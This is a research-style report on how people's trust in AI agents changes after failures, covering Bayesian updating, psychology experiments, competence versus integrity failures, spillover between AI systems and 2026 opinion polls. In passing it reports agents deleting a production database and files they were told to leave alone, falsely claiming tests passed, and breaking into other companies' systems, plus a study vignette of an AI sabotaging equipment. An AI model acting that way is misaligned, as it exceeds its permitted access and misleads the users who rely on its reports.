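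Incident databases don't reliably show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of agent failures in which the largest block of records comes from a single research site. It warns that none of the catalogue's counts estimate a failure rate, that vendors who disclose more look worse, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, reports that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

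*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use to measure failures relative to use. Use is growing substantially faster, which suggests a falling failure rate, but the incident index combines actual harms with foiled misuse and untested legal claims. The paper also says that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures in business settings, where nobody knows the true rate. If companies are disclosing a shrinking share of their failures, the incident index would grow more slowly than use even if reliability had not improved.

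Often, the mere fact that a failure made the news should hardly change a reader's estimate of how common such failures are. Suppose people run agents a million times a week, and the reader wonders whether 1 run in 100,000 or 1 in 50,000 causes a disaster. The first rate produces about 10 disasters a week and the second about 20. Either way, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%, so learning that one has happened barely helps the reader choose between the two rates. The news is more informative for someone who thought such a disaster was impossible, or who learns from it that their own backups are in the wrong place.

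### How people react to rare and vivid failures

Few people reason like this in practice. Psychologists have identified several habits that lead people to depart from Bayes' rule. Some make people revise their beliefs too much in response to new evidence, and others make them revise too little.

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) defines the availability heuristic as judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In a related version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that seeing an overturned car temporarily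 raises a driver's estimate of the risk of an accident in the same way, but they offer this as a common experience and did not test it.

A nine-second deletion followed by a written "confession" is easier to remember than thousands of uneventful tasks. Availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, should therefore make people overestimate the kinds of failure they have read about. It can also make them underestimate the kinds they haven't heard about. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about.

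A vivid story can also lead people to ignore statistics they already have. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a man picked from a group was an engineer and not a lawyer. Those who knew only that 70% of the group were engineers correctly said 70%. After reading a personality sketch that gave no clue to his profession, they said 50%, and so did people who had been told that 30% were engineers. In the defect example, someone who ignored the base rate in this way and treated sound and defective agents as equally common would put the probability of a defect after one failure at 98% instead of 72%.

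But people also tend to draw weaker conclusions than the evidence supports. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which people saw a sample of coloured balls and judged which of two urns it came from. The odds people gave were far less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. They also paid little attention to sample size. They thought 4 red balls and 1 white were stronger evidence for a mostly red urn than 12 red and 8 white, although the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the first sample and 16 to 1 for the second. A user with the same habit would react about equally to one failure in 20 tasks and 100 in 2,000, although the second record is much firmer evidence of a 5% failure rate.

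A strong reaction to a small accident can be more defensible. Paul Slovic, in *Perception of risk* (1987), proposed that accidents have "signal value", meaning that people respond to what an accident implies about future ones as well as to the harm it did. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, give the example of a train wreck that kills many people but causes little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if it suggests that the operators do not understand or control the risk. In Bayesian terms, the train has a long record, while the reactor might have a hidden defect. Because of signal value, people react more strongly when a technology is unfamiliar, and for a new agent that may well be right. It becomes a mistake when they keep reacting to each failure as if it revealed something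 new, even though the cause is known and the record is long.

Kasperson and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens to news of a failure as it spreads. They list four features of information that can amplify a risk: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the symbols attached to it. Volume alone can mislead, because several stories about one incident feel like several incidents. If the user at Beta(19, 1) reads five articles about one failure and counts each as a separate failure, the user's estimate drops to 76% instead of 90.5%. Overreaction can also increase the danger. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

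Society can also play risks down. Kasperson and colleagues mention smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, which are serious hazards that aroused relatively little public interest. The equivalent for agents would be small, frequent errors that do users a great deal of harm in total but get no news coverage. Kasperson and colleagues say their 1988 framework is not yet a developed theory, so it is more useful for suggesting where distortions may arise than for predicting their size.

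Whether people give a rare risk too much or too little weight seems to depend partly on whether they learn about it from a description or from experience. Hertwig and Erev review experiments in which people choose between a safe payment and a gamble with a rare outcome. Some people read the exact probabilities, while others learn them by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing what each one pays. Those who read the probabilities act as if the rare outcome were more likely than it is, and those who press buttons act as if it were less likely.

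Small samples explain some of this. When people could try the buttons freely before choosing, they typically did so only 11 to 19 times. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks, about 86% of new users would see no failures in their first 15 tasks. But samples of 50 or 100 draws reduced the gap without closing it, and researchers disagree about what explains the rest. Erev's later review, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, describes people with experience as behaving as if they believed "it won't happen to me". Hertwig and Erev give the example of Israeli drivers, many of whom paid for car radios with a detachable panel to deter thieves but stopped detaching it within a year.

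This suggests that people who read about an agent can trust it too little while people who use the same agent every day trust it too much. Users whose own agent has just failed may differ from both groups. Hertwig and Erev note that when a rare event does occur, it often has more impact than its likelihood justifies, and they list how long that impact lasts as an open question. None of these experiments involved AI agents, and most used small sums of money.

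### Measuring departures from the reasonable update

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the Beta distribution into a model of how people actually behave. A success adds a personal weight wˢ to α, and a failure adds a different weight wᶠ to β. If both weights are 1, the person updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If they are equal but larger than 1, the person reacts too strongly to each event but still ends up with the right estimate. If wᶠ is larger than wˢ, the error is permanent. For an agent that succeeds at rate r, trust eventually settles at

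r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

and this equals r only when the weights are equal. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a failure weight of 50 and a success weight of 20. Someone with those weights would eventually trust a 90% reliable agent as if it were 78% reliable, however long they used it.

The ratio of the failure weight to the success weight separates bias from the asymmetry that any reasonable person would show. If the user at Beta(19, 1) counts failures 2.5 times as much as successes, with wˢ at 1, one failure lowers trust to 84.4% instead of 90.5%, and recovery takes 48 successes instead of 19. Bayes' rule accounts for the drop to 90.5% and the 19 successes, so only the further drop and the 29 additional successes reflect bias.

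Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, in which drones detected threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. They predicted each person's trust from the drones' performance, the person's first ten trust ratings and occasional later ones. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model, in which a failure has the same effect however much experience a person has. For most people, the failure weight was larger than the success weight, so this group seems to have given failures more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

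That evidence of bias is suggestive at best. The model treats a trust rating as an estimated success rate, but people may also lower their ratings because a missed threat would be costly, which should affect the decision threshold instead. Fitting the model to participants' separate ratings of the drones' reliability would be a cleaner test. Participants also differed widely. Guo and Yang sorted them into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with performance and then settled, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", four people who reported almost no trust throughout. The label "Bayesian decision makers" is loose, since it covers anyone whose ratings followed the model, including people with very unequal weights.

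The model also assumes that the machine's ability never changes, which is unrealistic for an agent that gets regular updates. It further assumes that people see every result. *TIP* (2023) extends the model to people who learn about a robot from a teammate as well as from their own experience, and assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. A teammate's overall level of trust reflects the robot's successes as well as its failures, whereas a news story about one failure leaves out the successes.

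## Which failures cost the most trust?

People lose more trust after some failures than others, although the trust models described so far weight all failures equally. In experiments, the loss depends on how easy a person would have found the task, how much harm the failure could do and, less clearly, when it happens. There is reason to expect dishonesty to reduce trust more than incompetence does, though the evidence comes mostly from research on trust in people.

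### Errors on tasks that people find easy

*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson, 2006) describes two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and their performance suffered as a result. In the second, misses and false alarms had similar effects.

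Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that this happens because people judge an AI as they would a person. Suppose a strong maths student gets 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrong, and a weak student gets 10% and 60% wrong. A mistake on an easy question multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 10, while one on a hard question only doubles them. The same reasoning works for an AI only if questions that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 maths questions from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found the question.

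In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a hard question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and revised their estimate. When that answer was wrong, estimates fell further if the failed question was easy for people. The typical easy question had a human error rate of 9%, and the typical hard one had a rate of 77%. The published regression implies that a mistake on the easy question lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a mistake on the hard one. In a separate group that judged a human test-taker, the gap was about 11 points. Participants therefore made some allowance for the AI being different, but too little, since difficulty for humans did not predict this model's reliability.

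*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who thinks this way will take a silly arithmetic mistake as a sign that the AI is also bad at calculus.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that humans have already checked, so it fails mainly by answering the wrong question. They showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges, three useful and then two useless. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. The other group saw mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless but much less reasonable, such as answering the same question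 with advice on baby food brands.

Trust fell 75% further among people who saw the unreasonable mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second used the chatbot, so that result is fragile. The result for links is firmer, and it suggests that people reject a useful system partly because its mistakes look strange.

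The same way of thinking can produce overtrust. In another of their experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a maths question to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether the answer was right. Humans succeeded on 78% of the questions that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. Using humans for easy questions and the AI for hard ones was therefore best, with a 72% success rate on an equal mix. But when the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. They seem to have assumed that anything better than humans at hard questions must also be better at easy ones. When the researchers described the AI as a "black box", only 15% ended up choosing it for both.

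Whether an AI makes an error may matter more than how obvious the error is. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near a railway track. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed a barely visible person, and by about 12 more when it missed someone a human would easily have seen. Successes affected ratings less, and an AI that detected fifteen people was rated no higher than one that detected the only person present.

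### An experiment that found no difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard tasks, but found no significant difference. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success, under the willingness-to-pay method described earlier.

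Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding (p = 0.16). The standard error was about 1 cent, so the true difference could be as large as 3 cents, the same as the drop in bids after two additional errors. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of difficulty in this setting but not a modest one.

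Participants seem to have reacted too little to the number of errors. When success pays 50 cents, a tool that succeeds 90%, 70% or 50% of the time is worth an average of 45, 35 or 25 cents. Bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first and last group, but they fell by 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and they may have doubted their ability to do so. But even if those doubts reduced the tool's value by 40%, which would fully explain the first group's 27-cent bid, the bid after five errors should have been 15 cents, not 21.

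Several design differences could explain why difficulty mattered in the earlier studies but not here. The most important is probably that Anthis and colleagues showed participants the tool's overall error rate before they bid. Participants in the maths experiment saw a single answer and had to guess how good ChatGPT was in general, so the difficulty of the question was one of the few clues they had. Someone who already knows that a tool fails 30% of the time needs that clue less.

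The errors were also easy to predict, because they all fell on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. A participant could learn to bid low on one kind and high on the other, and the differences would partly cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with abilities very unlike a person's, such as a calculator, if they know where it fails.

The "hard" task in this experiment was also less difficult for people than the hard maths questions, which most people got wrong. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most adults could draw either.

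On a questionnaire, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be did fall slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.04). In the group that saw five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less if the errors were easy, while people who followed AI more closely did not. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it holds up, the effect of easy errors may shrink as people get used to AI that is very good at some things and poor at others.

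### Timing and severity

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when a single error occurred and how serious it was. Their 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for threats or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. It made one mistake, on the first image, on the last or at a random point, while a control group saw no mistakes. All the mistakes were false alarms, and 117 other people had judged beforehand which ones were severe. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end:

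| Type of error | On first image | At random point | On last image | No error (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A mild error barely lowered trust, regardless of when it came. A severe error lowered trust by 0.35 to 0.68 points compared with the control group in the same row, and the drop was largest when the error came last.

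The two control groups saw no errors, so the labels "severe" and "mild" meant nothing for them, yet their averages differ by 0.14, which gives a sense of the noise in these numbers. The gap between a severe error at the start and one at the end is 0.26, which has a p-value of roughly 0.06 with about 45 people in each group. The evidence that severe errors reduce trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that their timing matters.

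Freel and colleagues attribute the timing effect to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. An error on the last image also leaves no time for trust to recover, as it did through ordinary good performance in several of the experiments described earlier. If a system never changes, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't matter. For someone who starts with no information, thirteen successes and one failure give a Bayesian estimate of an 87.5% success rate in any order. But giving a recent failure more weight is reasonable for an agent that gets regular updates.

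Studies of robots have produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more. Freel and colleagues review one study in which people trusted a robot less when it failed at the end of a task than when it failed early or midway. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors reduced trust more when they came at the beginning. An early failure may affect how people judge everything that follows, while a late one is fresh in their minds when the researcher asks about trust. Freel and colleagues warn that if late errors reduce trust more, a company could inflate trust by arranging sessions to end with successes.

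The experiment doesn't show that military users react more strongly to errors, because a direct test found no significant difference between the military and social media scenarios. The paper does report that people were less forgiving in the military scenario, where severe errors on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. The equivalent drop in the social media scenario was 0.55 points and not statistically significant.

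One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That is a sensible reason to stop relying on the classifier for military decisions, even with a success rate above 90%. Another participant complained that the mistake could have led to deaths and that a human would not have made it. Severe errors may therefore lower trust partly because they also seem easy to avoid, but the experiment did not separate the effect of severity from the effect of seeming easy to avoid.

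The reaction to mild errors is harder to defend. A person who sees 13 successes and a mild failure has learned that the classifier makes mistakes, and the next mistake might be severe. Yet people who had seen a mild error trusted the classifier about as much as people who had seen none. The same thing could happen with agents, because the damage an action does often depends on luck or other people's precautions. If PocketOS had kept an easily accessible separate backup, the agent's error would have been the same, but far fewer people would have heard about it and Crane might have carried on as before.

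### Failures of ability and failures of honesty

Research on trust between people separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. A standard source is *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004) by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In one version the accountant was accused of misunderstanding the tax rules, and in the other of knowingly breaking them. Apologising restored more trust after the accusation of incompetence, while denying responsibility restored more after the accusation of dishonesty.

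Kim and colleagues explain this by how much people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence, but people expect honest individuals to be honest all the time, so one lie is strong evidence of dishonesty. Apologizing for a lie confirms it, which does more harm than the show of remorse does good. This implies that failures of integrity should usually damage trust more than failures of competence, although the experiment was mainly meant to compare responses to them.

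An agent can fail in ways that resemble either kind. It may be unable to fix a bug, may delete files the user told it to leave alone, or may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. A false report matters even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone, because the user's concern is how often its reports are false.

Bayes' rule suggests that a false report should usually reduce trust the most of the three, because it also casts doubt on the agent's earlier successes. The earlier user, who started with no information and saw 18 successes, lowered their estimate from 95% to 90.5% after one openly reported failure. Suppose they had checked only 4 of those 18 tasks and taken the agent's word for the rest. If they instead discover that the agent claimed success on a task it failed, and decide to ignore every report they didn't check, they are left with 4 successes and 1 failure,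 and their estimate falls to 71%. Ignoring all the unchecked reports is extreme, but even partly discounting them would make a false report lower trust more than an honest failure.

Users limit the damage an agent can do partly by telling it what not to touch. When an agent disregards one such instruction, the user has reason to doubt that it will follow the others, so each failure could do more damage even if failures are no more frequent. The user may reasonably respond by demanding a higher success rate or by enforcing the limits through permissions instead of written rules. But an agent may also miss an instruction because it was ambiguous or buried in a long conversation, which is closer to a failure of competence.

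There is little direct evidence on whether people react to machines in this way. *"I Don't Believe You"*, a 2019 study by Sarah Sebo and colleagues, had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot presented this as a matter of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied it. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented it as a matter of integrity and denied it. That is almost the reverse of what worked for the accountant, perhaps because the players had seen the robot break its promise. The study suggests that people distinguish between the two kinds of failure in a machine, but it doesn't show which kind damages trust more.

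An AI that invents an answer also blurs the distinction, because it has both failed to find the answer and misrepresented what it knows. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, reports an August 2026 study of such errors led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers interviewed 25 consumers, then asked 590 people in 15 European countries to read about a shopping assistant that gave either an accurate or an invented recommendation. People who read about the invented recommendation averaged 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others.

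That large gap shows that people minded the error, but not that they minded an invented answer more than an ordinary mistake, because no group in the study read about an ordinary mistake. The error was also linked to weaker intentions to use the assistant or buy the product, but only through "trust adjustment", the study's term for how far people revised their trust. This is less informative than it sounds, since people who say they now trust an assistant less will naturally also say they plan to use it less. Nordqvist notes that the study measured intentions, not purchases. A randomly assigned notice about the system did not significantly reduce the error's effect on expectations.

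### Does AI lose more trust than a human for the same mistake?

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In several experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do on their course. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, some saw a human's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's.

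People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Seeing the model's errors reduced their confidence in it much more than seeing the human's larger errors reduced their confidence in the human. Participants who chose the human, the worse forecaster, gave up expected earnings.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then revised their guess after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, while those who believed it came from people moved 30%.

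These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen one perform. A person can prefer algorithms at first and still abandon one that errs faster than they would abandon a human adviser. The alternative also matters. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and another person's.

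Some apparent aversion to algorithms may be a wish to stay in control. Irlenbusch describes a 2025 paper by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably better than they were. Without the human agents for comparison, this would have looked like distrust of machines. Irlenbusch also cites work by Filiz and colleagues in which aversion declined as people got feedback on how the algorithm's forecasts compared with their own. Drawing on a review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, Irlenbusch concludes that aversion and appreciation are responses to particular situations, not fixed attitudes.

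To test whether people punish AI more than humans, an experiment should show them the same error and change only who supposedly made it. Han and Ko did this with their financial advisers and found no significant difference. Two experiments summarised on the website OwnYourAI extended the comparison to apologies. Participants saw an AI or a human expert make accurate estimates of people's weight or attractiveness, then one large error. The adviser then offered no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that blamed either itself or outside circumstances. According to the summary, accepting blame generally works best for humans after a failure of competence, but this may not carry over to AI. The experimenters measured the apology's effect by comparing participants' reliance and confidence before and after it. Finding out whether the error itself reduced trust more for the AI than for the human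 would also require a measurement from before the error.

Even an unbiased person may lose more trust in an AI than in a human after the same mistake, because they expected more of the AI. Participants in the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux put ChatGPT's chance of answering correctly at 80% on average and a random person's at 64%. Under the counting model, if both beliefs rest on the same amount of evidence, a failure lowers the estimate for ChatGPT by 1.25 times as much (0.80/0.64). ChatGPT would then need four successes to return to its earlier estimate, while the human would need fewer than two. After one mistake each, an unbiased person would still think ChatGPT more likely to answer correctly. By contrast, many of Dietvorst's participants preferred the human even after seeing that the model was more accurate.

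## Does one agent's failure lower trust in other AI systems?

In experiments, people who read about one AI failing or misbehaving also think worse of other AIs, an effect researchers call spillover. People usually generalise this way more readily about AI than about other people. Spillover is much harder to find in opinion polls. On the most comparable poll question, Americans were no more pessimistic about AI in September 2026 than in March, although OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

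### From one government algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story, based on a real one, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

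The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Stories about other benefits produced similar gaps in a nationally representative sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 versus 4.78). Each gap is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as very similar to one another. In another experiment, participants rated how similar algorithms are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar people are at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

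Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the gap might have existed beforehand if people already expected algorithms to get benefits wrong more often. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment in which some participants also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who did not read this, and close to the 4.45 for a person. General distrust of algorithms would have persisted despite this information, so the 0.64-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the spillover from treating algorithms as interchangeable. However, the text was blunt enough that some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

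The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people no longer seeing the system as an outsider. But a human check is also a safeguard, so participants may just have expected the person to catch mistakes.

Spillover could cost people money they are entitled to. In three experiments, people read about a failure by either an algorithm or a human. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing, by 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 7, to apply for a public service if their own state or a federal agency's state counterpart used an algorithm. The experiments measured stated intentions, not actual applications.

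Longoni and colleagues attributed the same failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand, and asked participants how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The ratings were 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. A headline that blames "an AI agent" may therefore hurt other AI companies more than one that names the product.

### Judging all AIs by one misdeed

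Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the comparison group that the government experiments lacked. Participants read about an AI or human office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment so that the damage would excuse its late work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally.

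The first study had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. The second had 684, gave the assistant a name, "Ezal", and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings of immorality were after the misdeed:

| Who misbehaved | Group rated | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the individual's |
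|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 (not significant) | 3% |

In the first study, the group's rating rose for both chatbots and human assistants, and the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). In the second study, the rating rose only for AIs, which is the double standard in the paper's title.

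That phrase could mislead. The misdeed changed participants' views of AIs more than their views of humans, but they still rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). The larger change may also be reasonable. Participants had met thousands of people and probably knew of few AIs, so under the counting model described earlier, one bad example should change their view of AIs more.

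The study measured moral judgements, not trust, and the assistant in the story committed deliberate sabotage. An agent that deletes files because of a bad guess might not damage the reputation of other AIs as much.

### How far a failure spreads within one model

People are more selective when they can see exactly what an AI got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had done on a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

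For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change people's expectations about how it would do on the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict when expectations would change. It predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry will probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom won't change their expectations about arithmetic. On average, it gives a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures don't measure how large the changes are.

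People's sense of which tasks are related did not always match how the models performed. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve an almost identically worded problem, which it got wrong. The models in this study are now several generations old, so their particular errors matter less than the finding that people generalised from questions that looked alike.

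### When spillover is reasonable

A failure is evidence about a second system only if the second system might share its cause. In the earlier example of a hidden defect, one failure raised the probability that an agent was defective from 5% to 72%. If s is the chance that a second agent has the same defect status as the first, and the two are otherwise unrelated, the probability that the second is defective becomes

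s × 72% + (1 − s) × 5%

For another copy of the same agent, s is 1 and the probability is 72%. The probability is about 39% if s is 0.5 and about 12% if s is 0.1. For an unrelated system, it stays at 5%.

One agent's failure is some evidence about competing companies' models. They are separate systems, but their makers use similar training methods, and the earlier finding that models from different providers often choose the same wrong answer suggests that they share some weaknesses. When a coding agent ignores an instruction, users of a rival agent have some reason to watch for the same problem, but the failure is almost no evidence about a program that reads medical scans.

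The PocketOS deletion had at least two causes, each relevant to different people. The agent's bad guess should concern others who use the same model for similar work. The missing confirmation step should have concerned Railway's other customers, including those who used no AI, because a script or a careless engineer with the same token could have done the same damage. Until Railway changed its API, a Railway customer who used no AI had more reason to worry than someone using Cursor with a host that required confirmation and kept separate backups.

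By this test, much of the spillover between states in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues was probably unwarranted. They note that government agencies build their own systems or hire various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to resemble each other. Participants had no way of knowing this until they read it, and then they adjusted sensibly. Companies could try to limit spillover from a competitor's failure in the same way, by explaining which safeguard the competitor lacked and, if they have it, showing that they do.

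### American opinion before and after July 2026

If the July break-in lowered trust in AI generally, surveys that asked the same question before and after it might show a fall. Each pollster's results should be compared only with its own earlier results. In 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good. The results differ partly because Gallup also let respondents say that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer.

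The most useful comparisons come from two Quinnipiac University polls, released in March (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and September (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and from a panel that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Pollster and view | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
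| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (released 30 September) |
| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | – | 41.9% (17 February–20 March) | 39.5% (16 June–19 July) |
| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in their area | – | 48.9% | 60.6% |

Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points before the break-in and then fell by 2. The March poll covered 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. For two polls of that size, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change could range from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A large overall rise in pessimism is therefore unlikely, and if the break-in did push pessimism up sharply, something else must have offset it.

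But people can expect more harm from AI without trusting it less. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll also asked how often people could trust information generated by AI, and 21% answered "most" or "almost all" of the time. That was largely unchanged from April 2025, even though expectations of harm had risen a lot. The question is about chatbots' answers, though, and someone could trust those while refusing to give an agent access to their files.

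The September release was more relevant. It found that 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The March release has no equivalent figure. The September release also found that 33% worried more about autonomous agents harming humanity, while 52% worried more about people using AI to do so.

Annenberg interviewed 652 people for its second survey from 16 to 28 June and 668 from 7 to 19 July, so the results could in principle be split by date. It published only the combined results, which don't show whether the July group was more negative. A split would have limited value anyway, because the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 points and an effect would appear only if people had heard of the break-in by 19 July. Anthropic also disclosed intrusions by its own models that month, which would further complicate the comparison.

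Public opinion of AI was also changing for other reasons. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Because the Gallup survey is yearly, it can't link those declines to an event in July.

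Rising opposition to data centres is poor evidence that people trust AI systems less. Annenberg found a 12-point rise in opposition to building data centres locally, but no significant change in what people expected from AI overall. In the March Quinnipiac poll, most opponents cited electricity costs and water use. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) lists general distrust of AI among the reasons for opposition, along with concerns about land, the environment and bills.

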